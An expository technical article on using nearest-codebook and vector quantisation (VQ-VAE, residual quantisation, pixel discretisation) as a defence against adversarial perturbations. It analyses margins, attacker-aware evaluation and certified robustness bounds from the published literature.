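# Nearest-codebook quantisation as a defence against adversarial perturbations

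## Adversarial perturbations, codebooks and nearest-codeword rounding

Nearest-codebook quantisation is a step in a neural network that replaces a computed vector with the closest entry in a finite list of vectors, the codebook. Networks that compress or generate images and speech use it routinely. Several research groups have also proposed it as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a model err. They reason that if ordinary inputs produce vectors that already lie close to codebook entries, rounding to the nearest entry should leave those vectors roughly as they were and discard whatever an attacker added.

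### Perturbations and budgets

Adversarial perturbations can be very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph by altering its pixel values by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

Formally, an attacker starts from an input x with correct label y and looks for a perturbation δ such that the model misclassifies x + δ. A limit on the size of δ, the budget ε, keeps the change inconspicuous. The usual measure is the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate:

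||δ||∞ = max |δ_i| ≤ ε

The permitted inputs fill a box around x, known as the l-infinity ball. For images, a common budget is 8/255, which allows every colour value to change simultaneously by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

That last freedom explains much of the damage. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If the attacker changes each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. This effect grows with n even though the budget ε stays the same, so in high dimensions Goodfellow and colleagues could combine many negligible changes into one large one. Random noise of the same size doesn't build up this way because its effects mostly cancel. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) measured the gap on Whisper, a speech recogniser, in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. At a budget of 0.001, random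 noise left the word error rate at 5.21%, against 5.25% on clean speech, while an optimised perturbation raised it to 38.46%. Withstanding random noise is therefore a far easier test for a defence than withstanding an optimised perturbation.

To find the harmful direction, attackers use the gradient of the model's loss J with respect to the input, which gives the effect on the loss of a small nudge to each coordinate. (The loss is the number that training tries to make small.) The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step of full size:

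x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the model's weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25 gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the move in smaller steps. At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient, moves by a step size α in the direction of its sign, and pulls the result back into the box if it has strayed outside:

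x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x^t, y)) )

where Π is the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points in the box around a single image and found that the final losses barely differed. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has since become a standard test. Both methods need a usable gradient, though, and rounding takes it away.

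### Rounding pixels

The first defences of this kind rounded pixel values. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduced the colour depth of images. To keep i bits per value, they scaled each pixel to between 0 and 1, multiplied by 2^i − 1, rounded to a whole number and divided by 2^i − 1. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white. Averaged over a range of attacks, this raised accuracy on attacked MNIST digits from 13.00% to 62.70% and barely lowered it on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, rounding to four bits raised average accuracy on attacked images from 2.27% to 44.82%.

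In those experiments the attacker did not know about the rounding. Xu and colleagues advised against using the rounding alone, because an image made only of the values 0.49 and 0.51 looks uniformly grey, yet one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. The same year, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) described attacks that took one-bit rounding into account and succeeded on every MNIST image tried. These attacks needed larger changes, with an average Euclidean size of 3.86, compared with 1.38 without the defence.

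*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) turns each pixel into a row of bits instead of a coarser number. In a ten-level example from the workshop version, 0.66 becomes 0000001111 and 0.13 becomes 0111111111, so nearby values share most of their bits. Combined with adversarial training (training the model on attacked examples), the encoding appeared to raise accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 50.00% to 79.16%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then reduced accuracy to 0% when the encoding was used without adversarial training.

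Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* that both schemes round with a codebook, which is crude because its entries don't depend on the data. A codebook fitted to the data might do better. The defences that followed learn their codebooks in training and round vectors deep inside a network rather than pixels.

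### The vector-quantised autoencoder

Most of these defences build on the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced for generating images and sound. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle, which in a VQ-VAE is a codebook.

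The encoder first maps an input x to a set of vectors z_e(x), called the latent representation. In one experiment, it turned a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors.

Next comes the quantiser. It holds K vectors of the same length, e_1 to e_K, known as codewords. At each position it measures the distance from the encoder's vector to every codeword and substitutes the nearest:

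z_q(x) = e_k, where k = argmin_j ||z_e(x) − e_j||

The distance between the original vector and its replacement is the quantisation error. All the points that share a nearest codeword form that codeword's cell, and the quantiser replaces each of them with that codeword. The decoder then rebuilds the picture from the codewords alone.

With K = 512, each position carries nine bits, so the 1,024 positions hold about 42.6 times fewer bits than the original image. The reconstructions were only slightly blurrier than the originals. Van den Oord and colleagues suggested that such a model spends its capacity on features that span many pixels and not on noise and imperceptible detail, "which are often local". This could be useful to a defender because l-infinity perturbations are also hard to see, but they are not local. The FGSM attacks that Xu and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 changed more than 99%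 of the pixels. Compression that removes ordinary noise may or may not remove such a perturbation.

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = reconstruction error + ||sg[z_e(x)] − e||² + β ||z_e(x) − sg[e]||²

Here e is the chosen codeword, and sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder to make the output resemble the input. The middle term, the codebook loss, moves codewords towards the encoder's outputs without changing the encoder. The last term, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's outputs towards their codewords. Without this term, the outputs could keep growing faster than the codewords could follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set the weight β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave much the same results.

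According to *Generative Models* (2026), each codeword is meant to summarise a cluster of encoder outputs. Both distance terms in the loss penalise quantisation error on the training data, which is the main reason to expect clean inputs to land near codewords, but no term in the loss involves an attacked input.

Training such a model is difficult because gradients from the decoder cannot pass through the quantiser to the encoder. Suppose the codewords are 0 and 1. The quantiser returns 0 whether the encoder outputs 0.30 or 0.31, so its slope there is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the output jumps from 0 to 1.

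The straight-through estimator provides a usable surrogate for the quantiser's gradient, which is zero almost everywhere. The quantiser rounds as usual on the forward pass. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) explains that, on the backward pass, training copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as if the quantiser were absent. This surrogate gradient is biased, but *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes it as effective. According to *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023), the commitment loss helps keep the approximation accurate by pulling the encoder outputs and codebook together. Attackers can use the same technique, as Athalye and colleagues did.

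### Rounding what is left over

A single codebook rounds coarsely unless it is very large. Residual quantisation gets finer results by rounding in stages. The first codebook rounds the encoder's output, the second rounds the error that the first left behind, and so on. In symbols, with r_1 the encoder's output and Q_k the nearest-codeword lookup in codebook k:

q_k = Q_k(r_k), r_(k+1) = r_k − q_k

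The final vector is the sum of all the q_k. Rounding 7.38 works similarly: a first codebook of whole numbers gives 7 and leaves 0.38, and a second codebook of tenths gives 0.4 and leaves −0.02. Two 512-entry codebooks store 1,024 vectors in total but can express up to 262,144 different sums.

Neural audio codecs, which are learned compressors for sound, use this scheme. Prescott and colleagues tested codecs with between 2 and 32 codebooks in use. A codec using few codebooks rounds severely and may remove speech along with the attack. Using many codebooks reproduces the sound faithfully, but may also preserve the perturbation.

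### The defence in two forms

One defence places a VQ-VAE in front of an existing classifier as a purifier. The VQ-VAE reconstructs each input, and the unchanged classifier receives the reconstruction. In *PUREVQ-GAN*, Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) built such a purifier for images, with an extra network that pushes the reconstructions to look realistic. They argue that it works because a perturbation "cannot precisely control which codebook vectors are selected", but an attacker who knows the codebook can try to control that selection. Their experiments concern poisoning, where the attacker plants altered examples in the training data, not attacks on a finished model.

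The alternative is to build the quantiser into the classifier, so that the later layers receive only codewords. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) compare the two designs in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, where the task is to classify radio signals into six waveform types. Both designs use the same encoder and quantiser architecture. In the purifier, a decoder follows the quantiser, so the codebook learns to preserve whatever helps to rebuild the signal. The built-in version replaces the decoder with a classification layer, so its codebook learns to preserve whatever separates the six types. The purifier works with a deployed classifier as it is, whereas the built-in quantiser requires training a new one.

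Not every such defence always takes the nearest codeword. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda, 2025), an earlier paper on radio signals, draws each codeword at random, with a probability that falls with its distance from the encoder's vector. The same clean signal can therefore receive different codewords on two runs, so a changed codeword does not by itself indicate an attack.

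Both designs assume that clean inputs have smaller quantisation error than adversarially perturbed ones, which can be called the closeness assumption. Even if this holds, an attack may change the chosen codewords, since a vector can lie near its codeword and still be movable into another cell. The number of changed codewords does not determine whether the prediction changes, because a classifier may keep its answer after a dozen changes or switch it after one.

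### Which model the attacker optimised against

An attack result means little unless we know which function's gradient the attacker used. Here f is the classifier and C is the quantising step in front of it. In a quantiser-unaware attack, the attacker optimises the perturbation against f alone, and the experimenter adds C only when measuring accuracy. In a quantiser-aware attack, the attacker optimises against the whole pipeline f(C(x)), using a surrogate for the gradient of the rounding step. The distinction also applies when the quantiser is inside the classifier, because the attacker may compute the perturbation on a similar network without a quantiser.

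A quantiser-unaware attack is a useful but easier test, of whether the defence disrupts a perturbation made for a different system. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), on defences that try to detect attacks, describes the equivalent evaluation as having the weakest threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises assuming that the attacker knows the defence completely. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) criticises the evaluation of an earlier defence for image compressors because it left the defence out of the attack, although the designs of standard compressors are public.

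Papers differ on whether a "white-box" attacker knows about the defence. For Athalye and colleagues, the term means full access to both the classifier and the defence. Xu and colleagues used "white-box attack techniques" with an attacker unaware of the rounding, and Prescott and colleagues call PGD that ignores the codec a "non-adaptive white-box baseline". *RAID* (2020) divides white-box attackers into static ones, who do not know of the defence, and adaptive ones, who do. Chen and colleagues call an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence "gray box", while *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses "black-box".

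Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic state that they study "white-box attacks only" in their radio experiments, meaning attacks based on a known model, but this wording leaves open whether the attacks take the quantiser into account. For the built-in design, their attack formula takes the gradient with the weights of the quantised classifier itself. For the purifier design, the formula contains the classifier's weights but nothing from the VQ-VAE in front of it, as one would expect for a quantiser-unaware attack.

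## The geometric argument and what it requires

A perturbation reaches the quantiser as a shift in the latent representation, whichever model the attacker optimises against. At a single position, the encoder maps the clean input to a vector z, whose nearest codeword is e_i, and the attacked input to z + d. Whether rounding helps depends on the size of the shift, ||d||, and on the margin, the smallest shift that would give z a different codeword. The quantisation error, ||z − e_i||, matters only through its effect on the margin.

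### From training losses to erased perturbations

The argument starts with the codebook and commitment losses, which pull encoder outputs and codewords together during training. Some implementations drop the codebook loss and, as *Generative Models* describes, set each codeword to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. This has much the same effect, because the average of a set of points minimises the total squared distance to them. Clean inputs that resemble the training data should then be encoded near codewords too, making the residual r = z − e_i short.

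A perturbation should lengthen it. While z + d stays in its cell, the new squared quantisation error is

||r + d||² = ||r||² + 2 r·d + ||d||²

If d is as likely to point against r as along it, the middle term averages to zero:

E||r + d||² = ||r||² + E||d||²

In high dimensions this describes almost every random shift, because two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The purifier that Branch and colleagues built uses 256 numbers per vector, so the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically around 1/16. This is the reasoning behind the closeness assumption.

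A longer residual does not by itself remove a perturbation, however. If the shift is smaller than the margin, the quantiser erases it by returning the same codeword, and the later layers receive exactly what the clean input would have given them. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, apply this to agents that learn by trial and error. They round each number in the agent's observation separately. When all the perturbed values within the budget fall inside one cell, they round to the same codeword.

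A smaller codebook has larger cells, so it erases more of the variation in its input. Luu and colleagues tested codebooks of 8 to 256 codewords in a model that predicts a simulated walker's actions from its state. Smaller codebooks withstood a ten-step PGD attack better but were slightly less accurate on clean states, while larger ones performed more like a model with no quantiser.

### The margin

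The codeword changes from e_i to a rival e_j when the shifted vector crosses the boundary between their cells, where the two distances are equal:

||z + d − e_i||² = ||z + d − e_j||²

Expanding both sides, ||d||² cancels, which leaves

2 d·(e_j − e_i) = ||z − e_j||² − ||z − e_i||²

The shifts that satisfy this equation end on a flat boundary, halfway between the two codewords and at right angles to the line joining them. The shortest of them points straight from e_i towards e_j, and for that direction the dot product is simply ||d|| times ||e_i − e_j||. So

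margin to e_j = (||z − e_j||² − ||z − e_i||²) / (2||e_i − e_j||)

and the margin of z is the smallest such value over all rivals.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the same formula for classifiers that label an input by its nearest stored prototype. These classifiers compare the input itself with the prototypes, so an attacker must change the input by at least the margin to change the label. A VQ-VAE compares the encoder's output z with the codebook, so the margin applies to changes in z. Turning it into a bound on pixel changes requires knowing how far a given change in the input can move z.

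A simpler condition uses the separation s, the smallest distance between any two codewords. Write q for the quantisation error. The shifted vector lies at most q + ||d|| from e_i. If that is less than s/2, every other codeword must be more than s/2 away, so the codeword cannot change. In other words, rounding erases the shift whenever

||d|| < s/2 − q

Closeness therefore matters only relative to separation. Suppose we shrink the encoder's outputs and the codebook tenfold and have the decoder multiply by ten to compensate. The quantisation error falls tenfold, and the codebook and commitment losses fall a hundredfold. But the separation and the attacker's shift also fall tenfold, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. A small quantisation error reported without the separation tells us very little. (Chen and colleagues turned separation into a formal guarantee for pixel codebooks.)

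### An example with two codewords

If the codewords are at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the clean input produces z = (0.5, 0), then the quantisation error is 0.5, the separation is 4 and the margin is (3.5² − 0.5²) / 8 = 1.5.

| Shift | Shifted vector | Codeword | Quantisation error | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 towards the rival | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
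| 1.6 towards the rival | (2.1, 0) | (4, 0) | 1.9 | 4 |
| 3 towards the rival | (3.5, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10 sideways | (0.5, 10) | (0, 0) | 10.01 | 0 |

Rounding erases the shift of 1. The shift of 1.6 crosses the boundary, so the quantiser turns it into a jump of 4, two and a half times as large. The shift of 3 causes the same jump but ends only 0.5 from the wrong codeword, as close as the clean vector was to the right one. A detector that looks for large quantisation errors would miss this attack and flag the harmless sideways shift. Sideways shifts of any length are harmless here because both codewords lie on the same horizontal line, but a real codebook usually has other codewords in other directions too.

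A smaller quantisation error doesn't guarantee a larger margin. The point (0, 2) has a quantisation error of 2, four times that of the clean vector above, yet its margin is (20 − 4) / 8 = 2, which is larger than 1.5. For this point s/2 − q is zero, so the simpler condition guarantees no margin. That condition is conservative because it allows for the residual pointing straight at the nearest rival.

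Quantisation still protects the model better, on the whole, when clean vectors lie close to their codewords and so away from the boundaries between them. Suppose codewords sit 4 apart along a line, with clean values spread evenly between them. A shift of 1 to the right carries one value in four across a boundary, and each of those jumps by 4 when rounded. The average change is still 1, so rounding has only concentrated it in fewer values. The root-mean-square change, which gives large jumps more weight, doubles from 1 to 2. If every clean value instead lies within 0.5 of its codeword, the same shift carries none across a boundary and the change after rounding is zero.

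### Many positions at once

A latent representation has many positions, and an attack can change the codeword at any of them. Suppose that it changes the codeword at each of 64 positions with a probability of 2%, independently. Only about 27% of inputs (0.98^64) would then keep every codeword, even though the average input loses just 1.3 of them. For 90% of inputs to keep every codeword, the probability at each position would have to be about 0.16%. With 1,024 positions, as in the image model of van den Oord and colleagues, about one input in a billion would keep every codeword at a 2% rate.

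Treating positions as independent is a simplification. Neighbouring positions depend on overlapping parts of an image, so changes probably come in clusters. If so, more inputs would have no changes at all for the same average rate of change.

Kyatham, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience*, made a similar calculation for a purifier whose quantiser turns each of 64 latent numbers into +1 if it lies within 0.674 of zero and −1 otherwise. They trained the encoder to limit how far an attack moves these numbers, and assumed that each moves by 0.03 and that the clean numbers follow a bell curve. Their formula gives each bit about a 1.9% chance of flipping. They point out that the probability of exactly six flips is only about 0.12%, but by the same formula only 29% of inputs would keep all 64 bits.

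That may not matter if the decoder can tolerate a few wrong bits, and in their experiments it often could. On MNIST, more than 90% of the attacked digits had fewer than 6% of their bits flipped, and classification accuracy stayed high. The prediction can thus stay correct even when the codewords change, but this robustness comes from the decoder and the classifier rather than the geometry of the cells.

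### What training leaves free

The losses constrain the encoder only on clean training data. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic credit the commitment loss with "preventing the encoding of irrelevant perturbations", but they compute it on clean waveforms. An encoder that sent a slightly altered waveform to a distant cell would incur no extra loss. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, report that earlier researchers similarly traced the fragility of autoencoders without a codebook to a training objective that cannot control the encoder away from the data. Even on clean data, the codebook and commitment losses average over positions, so a model can do well on both while a few positions sit close to a boundary, and a few may be all an attacker needs.

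The encoder can also magnify a small change in the input. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplying these constants gives an upper limit for a stack of layers, so ten layers with a constant of 1.5 could stretch a distance by up to about 58 times. Actual stretching is usually less than the limit, but ||d|| is still hard to estimate from a pixel budget of 8/255 alone. Some defences train the encoder to keep this stretching small.

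An attacker's choice of d can also depend on the residual r, so the term 2 r·d need not average to zero. A shift with d = −r puts the vector on its codeword. The same freedom changes the calculation by Kyatham and colleagues. Their 1.9% comes from a band around the threshold at +0.674, but there is a second threshold at −0.674. An attacker free to choose the direction of every latent shift could flip any bit within 0.03 of either threshold, which doubles the figure to 3.8% and leaves about 8% of inputs with every bit intact. The 8% is pessimistic because attackers control pixels, not latent numbers, and so rarely have that much freedom.

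Attackers can also target a particular region of latent space. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that perturbs an image of one class until its internal representation resembles that of a target image from another class, while limiting how much the pixels change. When they converted the resulting representations back into images, the images looked like the targets. If such an attack matched the representation of a clean target image closely enough, the quantiser would choose the target's codewords, with quantisation errors as small as the target's own.

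More ordinary attacks tend to have a similar effect. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared images in the last convolutional layer of several classifiers. Many attacked images had moved away from real images of their own class, and the great majority had moved much closer to real images of the class the attacker wanted. These classifiers had no codebook, but one fitted to such a layer would put codewords where real images gather, and the attacked images had mostly moved towards those regions.

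### When rounding makes the error larger

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured an effect similar to the example's jump from 1.6 to 4. They studied networks that save memory and computation by storing their activations, the numbers passed between layers, with only a few bits each. Each number is rounded to one of a few evenly spaced levels. This is cruder than finding the nearest vector in a learned codebook, but the same boundary effect applies.

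One experiment attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and compared the clean and attacked activations after the first convolutional layer. Rounding the activations to three bits reduced the gap between them when the budget was small, but widened it above a budget of about 3/255. The gap also grew from layer to layer, and faster in networks with fewer bits. A perturbation that is initially small enough to erase can therefore be too large to erase by the time it reaches a quantiser deep in the network.

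Quantising activations sharply reduced accuracy under attack. With an FGSM budget of 8, a network with full-precision activations classified 39.3% of images correctly, compared with 30.2% for five-bit activations and 14.1% for three-bit activations. On clean images the same networks scored 94.8%, 94.7% and 92.8%, so ordinary testing would barely have revealed the problem.

Lin and colleagues then trained the networks to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1 or below. With the strongest version of this penalty, accuracy under attack rose to 49.1% at full precision and 51.8% with five bits. Rounding now added 2.7 percentage points, but most of the improvement came from the penalty. This fits the margin condition, under which rounding helps once something else has made the shift small.

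### The off-manifold hypothesis

The closeness assumption is related to an older idea, which many researchers hold, that natural inputs lie on or near a manifold and adversarial examples lie off it. A manifold here is a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A codebook can roughly approximate that surface in latent space, and the quantisation error can then serve as a proxy for the distance from it.

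Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built a defence on this hypothesis, using autoencoders trained only on clean images. The distance between an image and its reconstruction estimated the image's distance from the manifold, and detectors rejected images for which it was too large. A "reformer" replaced the remaining images with their reconstructions, to try to move slightly perturbed ones back onto the manifold. Against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, MagNet correctly classified more than 99% of attacked MNIST digits for nine of the ten attacks tried. When the attacker also optimised against the reformer, every adversarial example succeeded. Choosing at random among several autoencoders, so that the attacker could not know which one was in use, raised accuracy to 80%.

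Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated MagNet in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders as stand-ins for the defender's and searched for perturbations that fooled the classifier after reconstruction by each one, adding a penalty whenever a detector's distance exceeded its threshold. These perturbations fooled the real defence on 99% of MNIST digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Their average Euclidean size rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows that a defence checks quantisation error could penalise it in the same way, so that check would be unreliable against them.

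Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a purifier trained to move attacked images back to the manifold. It moved their attacked images further from the originals instead, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

Both defences might have failed because their autoencoders learned the manifold badly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, ruled out that explanation by choosing a manifold they could define exactly. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million new ones and found no errors.

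They then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, returning to the sphere after every step so that each attacked point was as legitimate as the clean one. This found errors at an average distance of only 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples all lie exactly on the data manifold, so a perfect measure of distance from it would give zero for all of them.

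Gilmer and colleagues also proved that this is hard to avoid. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For n = 500, the limit is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1%, and still only about 0.23 at one in ten million. The limit is so small because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any region that covers a fixed share of it.

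The paper leaves open how far its result on two spheres applies to photographs. Even on the spheres, the problem doesn't always occur. The attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, and a simpler type of network learned the 500-dimensional task perfectly. But the result still shows that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold, and a defence that works by measuring or removing distance from the manifold will miss those that do.

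### The capacity argument

Some defenders rely less on distances than on how little information the code can carry. The purifier by Branch and colleagues encodes a CIFAR-10 image as an 8 by 8 grid of positions, using a codebook of 512 codewords. At 9 bits per position, the code has 576 bits, whereas the raw image has 32 × 32 × 3 × 8 = 24,576. In their view, the code can hold a natural image but is "insufficient for encoding both image content and poison signal". Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic reason similarly about radio signals, which they compress into 64 positions with 128 codewords, or 448 bits instead of 65,536.

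This argument is weak because the attacker only has to change which bits get through the bottleneck, not send the perturbation through alongside the image. A code that can represent both a dog and a ship has enough capacity for an attacker to turn one into the other. Attackers can fool even an ordinary ten-class classifier, which reduces its input to a single label carrying at most 3.3 bits.

Branch and colleagues also report a reconstruction quality above 40 decibels, which they call near-lossless. That corresponds to a typical error of at most 2.6 steps out of 255. It is hard to see how a code with less than a fifth of a bit per colour value could be that accurate. If it were, the reconstructions would be accurate enough to preserve much of an 8-step perturbation, and the capacity argument would no longer be convincing.

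Compression can make a model more fragile. In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) proved a result for any smooth function that turns N numbers into M. For small enough perturbations, the worst one moves the output at least √(N/M) times as far as a random one of the same Euclidean size does on average. For a classifier that reduces the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to ten class scores, that factor is at least 17.5.

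The theorem applies less directly to codebooks. Before rounding, the purifier by Branch and colleagues represents an image as 64 vectors of 256 numbers each, or 16,384 numbers in all. That is more than the image contains, so the theorem gives no useful limit for the representation as a whole. For a single vector, the factor is at least 3.5. Nearly all the compression happens in the rounding, which isn't smooth, and the effect of a perturbation at that step depends on the margin.

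Results for other kinds of bottleneck are discouraging. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding (2026)*, a survey of neural image compressors, describes attacks that ruin the reconstruction, increase the number of bits, or both. Korshunova and colleagues re-examined classifiers trained to keep as little information about the input as possible, which use random noise instead of a codebook. On MNIST, restarting PGD from enough random points reduced the classifiers' accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, one of these models kept 15.8% accuracy under a mixture of stronger attacks, compared with zero for undefended networks, but the results varied widely between training runs.

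A toy problem from the same paper shows one way such training can go wrong. Each example has two numbers. The first lies between −10 and 10, and its sign always gives the correct label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. A classifier needs only one bit, the sign of the first number, and relying on that alone would make it hard to attack because the first number is usually far from zero. Limiting how much information got through did not stop the trained classifier from using the second number as well, so an attacker could cause errors just by shifting that number by 1.

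## What can be proved: separated codewords and certificates

The margin determines which shifts rounding erases, but a defender can only use it with a limit on how far an attack can move the quantiser's input. When the quantiser rounds pixels, that limit is the budget ε, because no encoder comes before the rounding to magnify the perturbation. The clearest proofs are therefore for pixel codebooks.

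Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a codebook fitted to the data would succeed where evenly spaced levels had failed. They show why it might with a one-pixel example, in which images of one class have values near 0.6 and images of the other have values near 1. Codewords at 0 and 1 round both classes to 1, whereas codewords at 0.6 and 1 keep them apart. In general, they want codewords far enough apart that an attacker has trouble moving pixels between them, yet representative enough that a classifier can work from the rounded image.

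### Images made of well-separated colours

Their proof uses an idealised model of how images arise. The model first draws a "skeleton" image in which every pixel is exactly one of k true codewords. Any two true codewords are at least Γ apart, and all are equally common. The model then moves each pixel by a random deviation ζ, whose length is at most Γ/8 and is more often small than large:

Pr(||ζ|| = t) = α exp(−t²/σ²)

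Here σ sets the typical size of the deviations and α makes the probabilities add up to 1. All distances in the paper's theory are l-infinity distances, so the distance between two colours is their largest difference in any one channel.

The defender has to find the true codewords from training images. The algorithm takes the most frequent pixel value as its first codeword, discards every pixel within a radius r of it, and repeats until it has k codewords. Chen and colleagues prove that if r = 2ν and Γ > 16ν, each true codeword gets a learned codeword within ν of it, with probability at least 1 − δ. The error ν is

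ν = σ √( log( 1 / (1/k − 2γ/α) ) ), with γ = √( (4/N) log(K/δ) )

where N is the number of training pixels and K the number of levels per colour channel. With unlimited data γ disappears and ν becomes σ√(log k). For two codewords that is 0.83σ, so the true codewords must be more than about 13σ apart. For 300 codewords they must be more than about 38σ apart.

Proposition 1 then concerns an attacker with any budget ε up to 5ν. Let T be the rounding step, F the classifier, x the clean image, y its label and u its skeleton. With probability at least 1 − δ,

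Pr[ F(T(z)) = y for every z within ε of x ] ≥ min over G of Pr[ F(G(u)) = y ]

where G ranges over all the ways of replacing each true codeword with a value within ν of it.

An attacked pixel lies at most Γ/8 + 5ν from its true codeword, and so at most Γ/8 + 6ν from the learned version of that codeword. Every other learned codeword is at least Γ − Γ/8 − 6ν away. The first bound is smaller than the second whenever ν < Γ/16, which the proposition assumes, so no attack within the budget can change any pixel's codeword.

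The only remaining error comes from the codebook. The classifier might receive white as 0.98 instead of 1, but it receives the same 0.98 whatever the attacker does. If it tolerates that error, its prediction doesn't change. Chen and colleagues call this a fivefold boost, because a classifier that tolerates codeword errors of size ν is then protected against attacks of size 5ν. The factor of five depends partly on how they state the result. The same arithmetic works for any attack budget ε with ε + ν < 3Γ/8, so a more accurate codebook withstands larger attacks, up to a limit set by the separation.

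The proof requires clean pixels to lie close to their codewords relative to Γ. It does not require the other half of the closeness assumption, which is that attacked pixels lie further away.

### A certificate for one image at a time

Real images need not follow this model, so Chen and colleagues also derive a test that works on any given image. Let p be a pixel and c* its nearest codeword. An attack within the budget can only move p into the cell of a codeword in the set

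C(p) = { c : ||p − c|| < ||p − c*|| + 2ε }

This holds because a shift of at most ε can increase the distance to c* by at most ε and reduce the distance to another codeword c by at most ε. If c starts at least 2ε further away than c*, c cannot end up closer than c*.

The attacker can then produce exactly the images that give each pixel one of its reachable codewords. If the classifier labels all of these images correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed, and the original image has a certificate. The share of test images with a certificate, less a small allowance for sampling error, is a lower bound on accuracy under any such attack.

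Chen and colleagues computed certificates for 10,000 MNIST digits with a two-codeword codebook:

| Budget ε | Certified | Some candidate misclassified | Too many candidates to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
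| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.1, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence lowers the figure from 96.43% to 94.97%. The best earlier figure cited is 94.18%, from a much more elaborate method.

The collapse at larger budgets happens because there are too many candidates to check. Each pixel that can reach both codewords doubles the number of candidates. Chen and colleagues stopped at 2^30 candidates for the smaller budgets and at 2^25, about 34 million, from ε = 0.2 upwards. With codewords at 0 and 1, a pixel can reach both at ε = 0.1 if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6. At ε = 0.3 the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8, and an image with 26 such pixels exceeds the limit.

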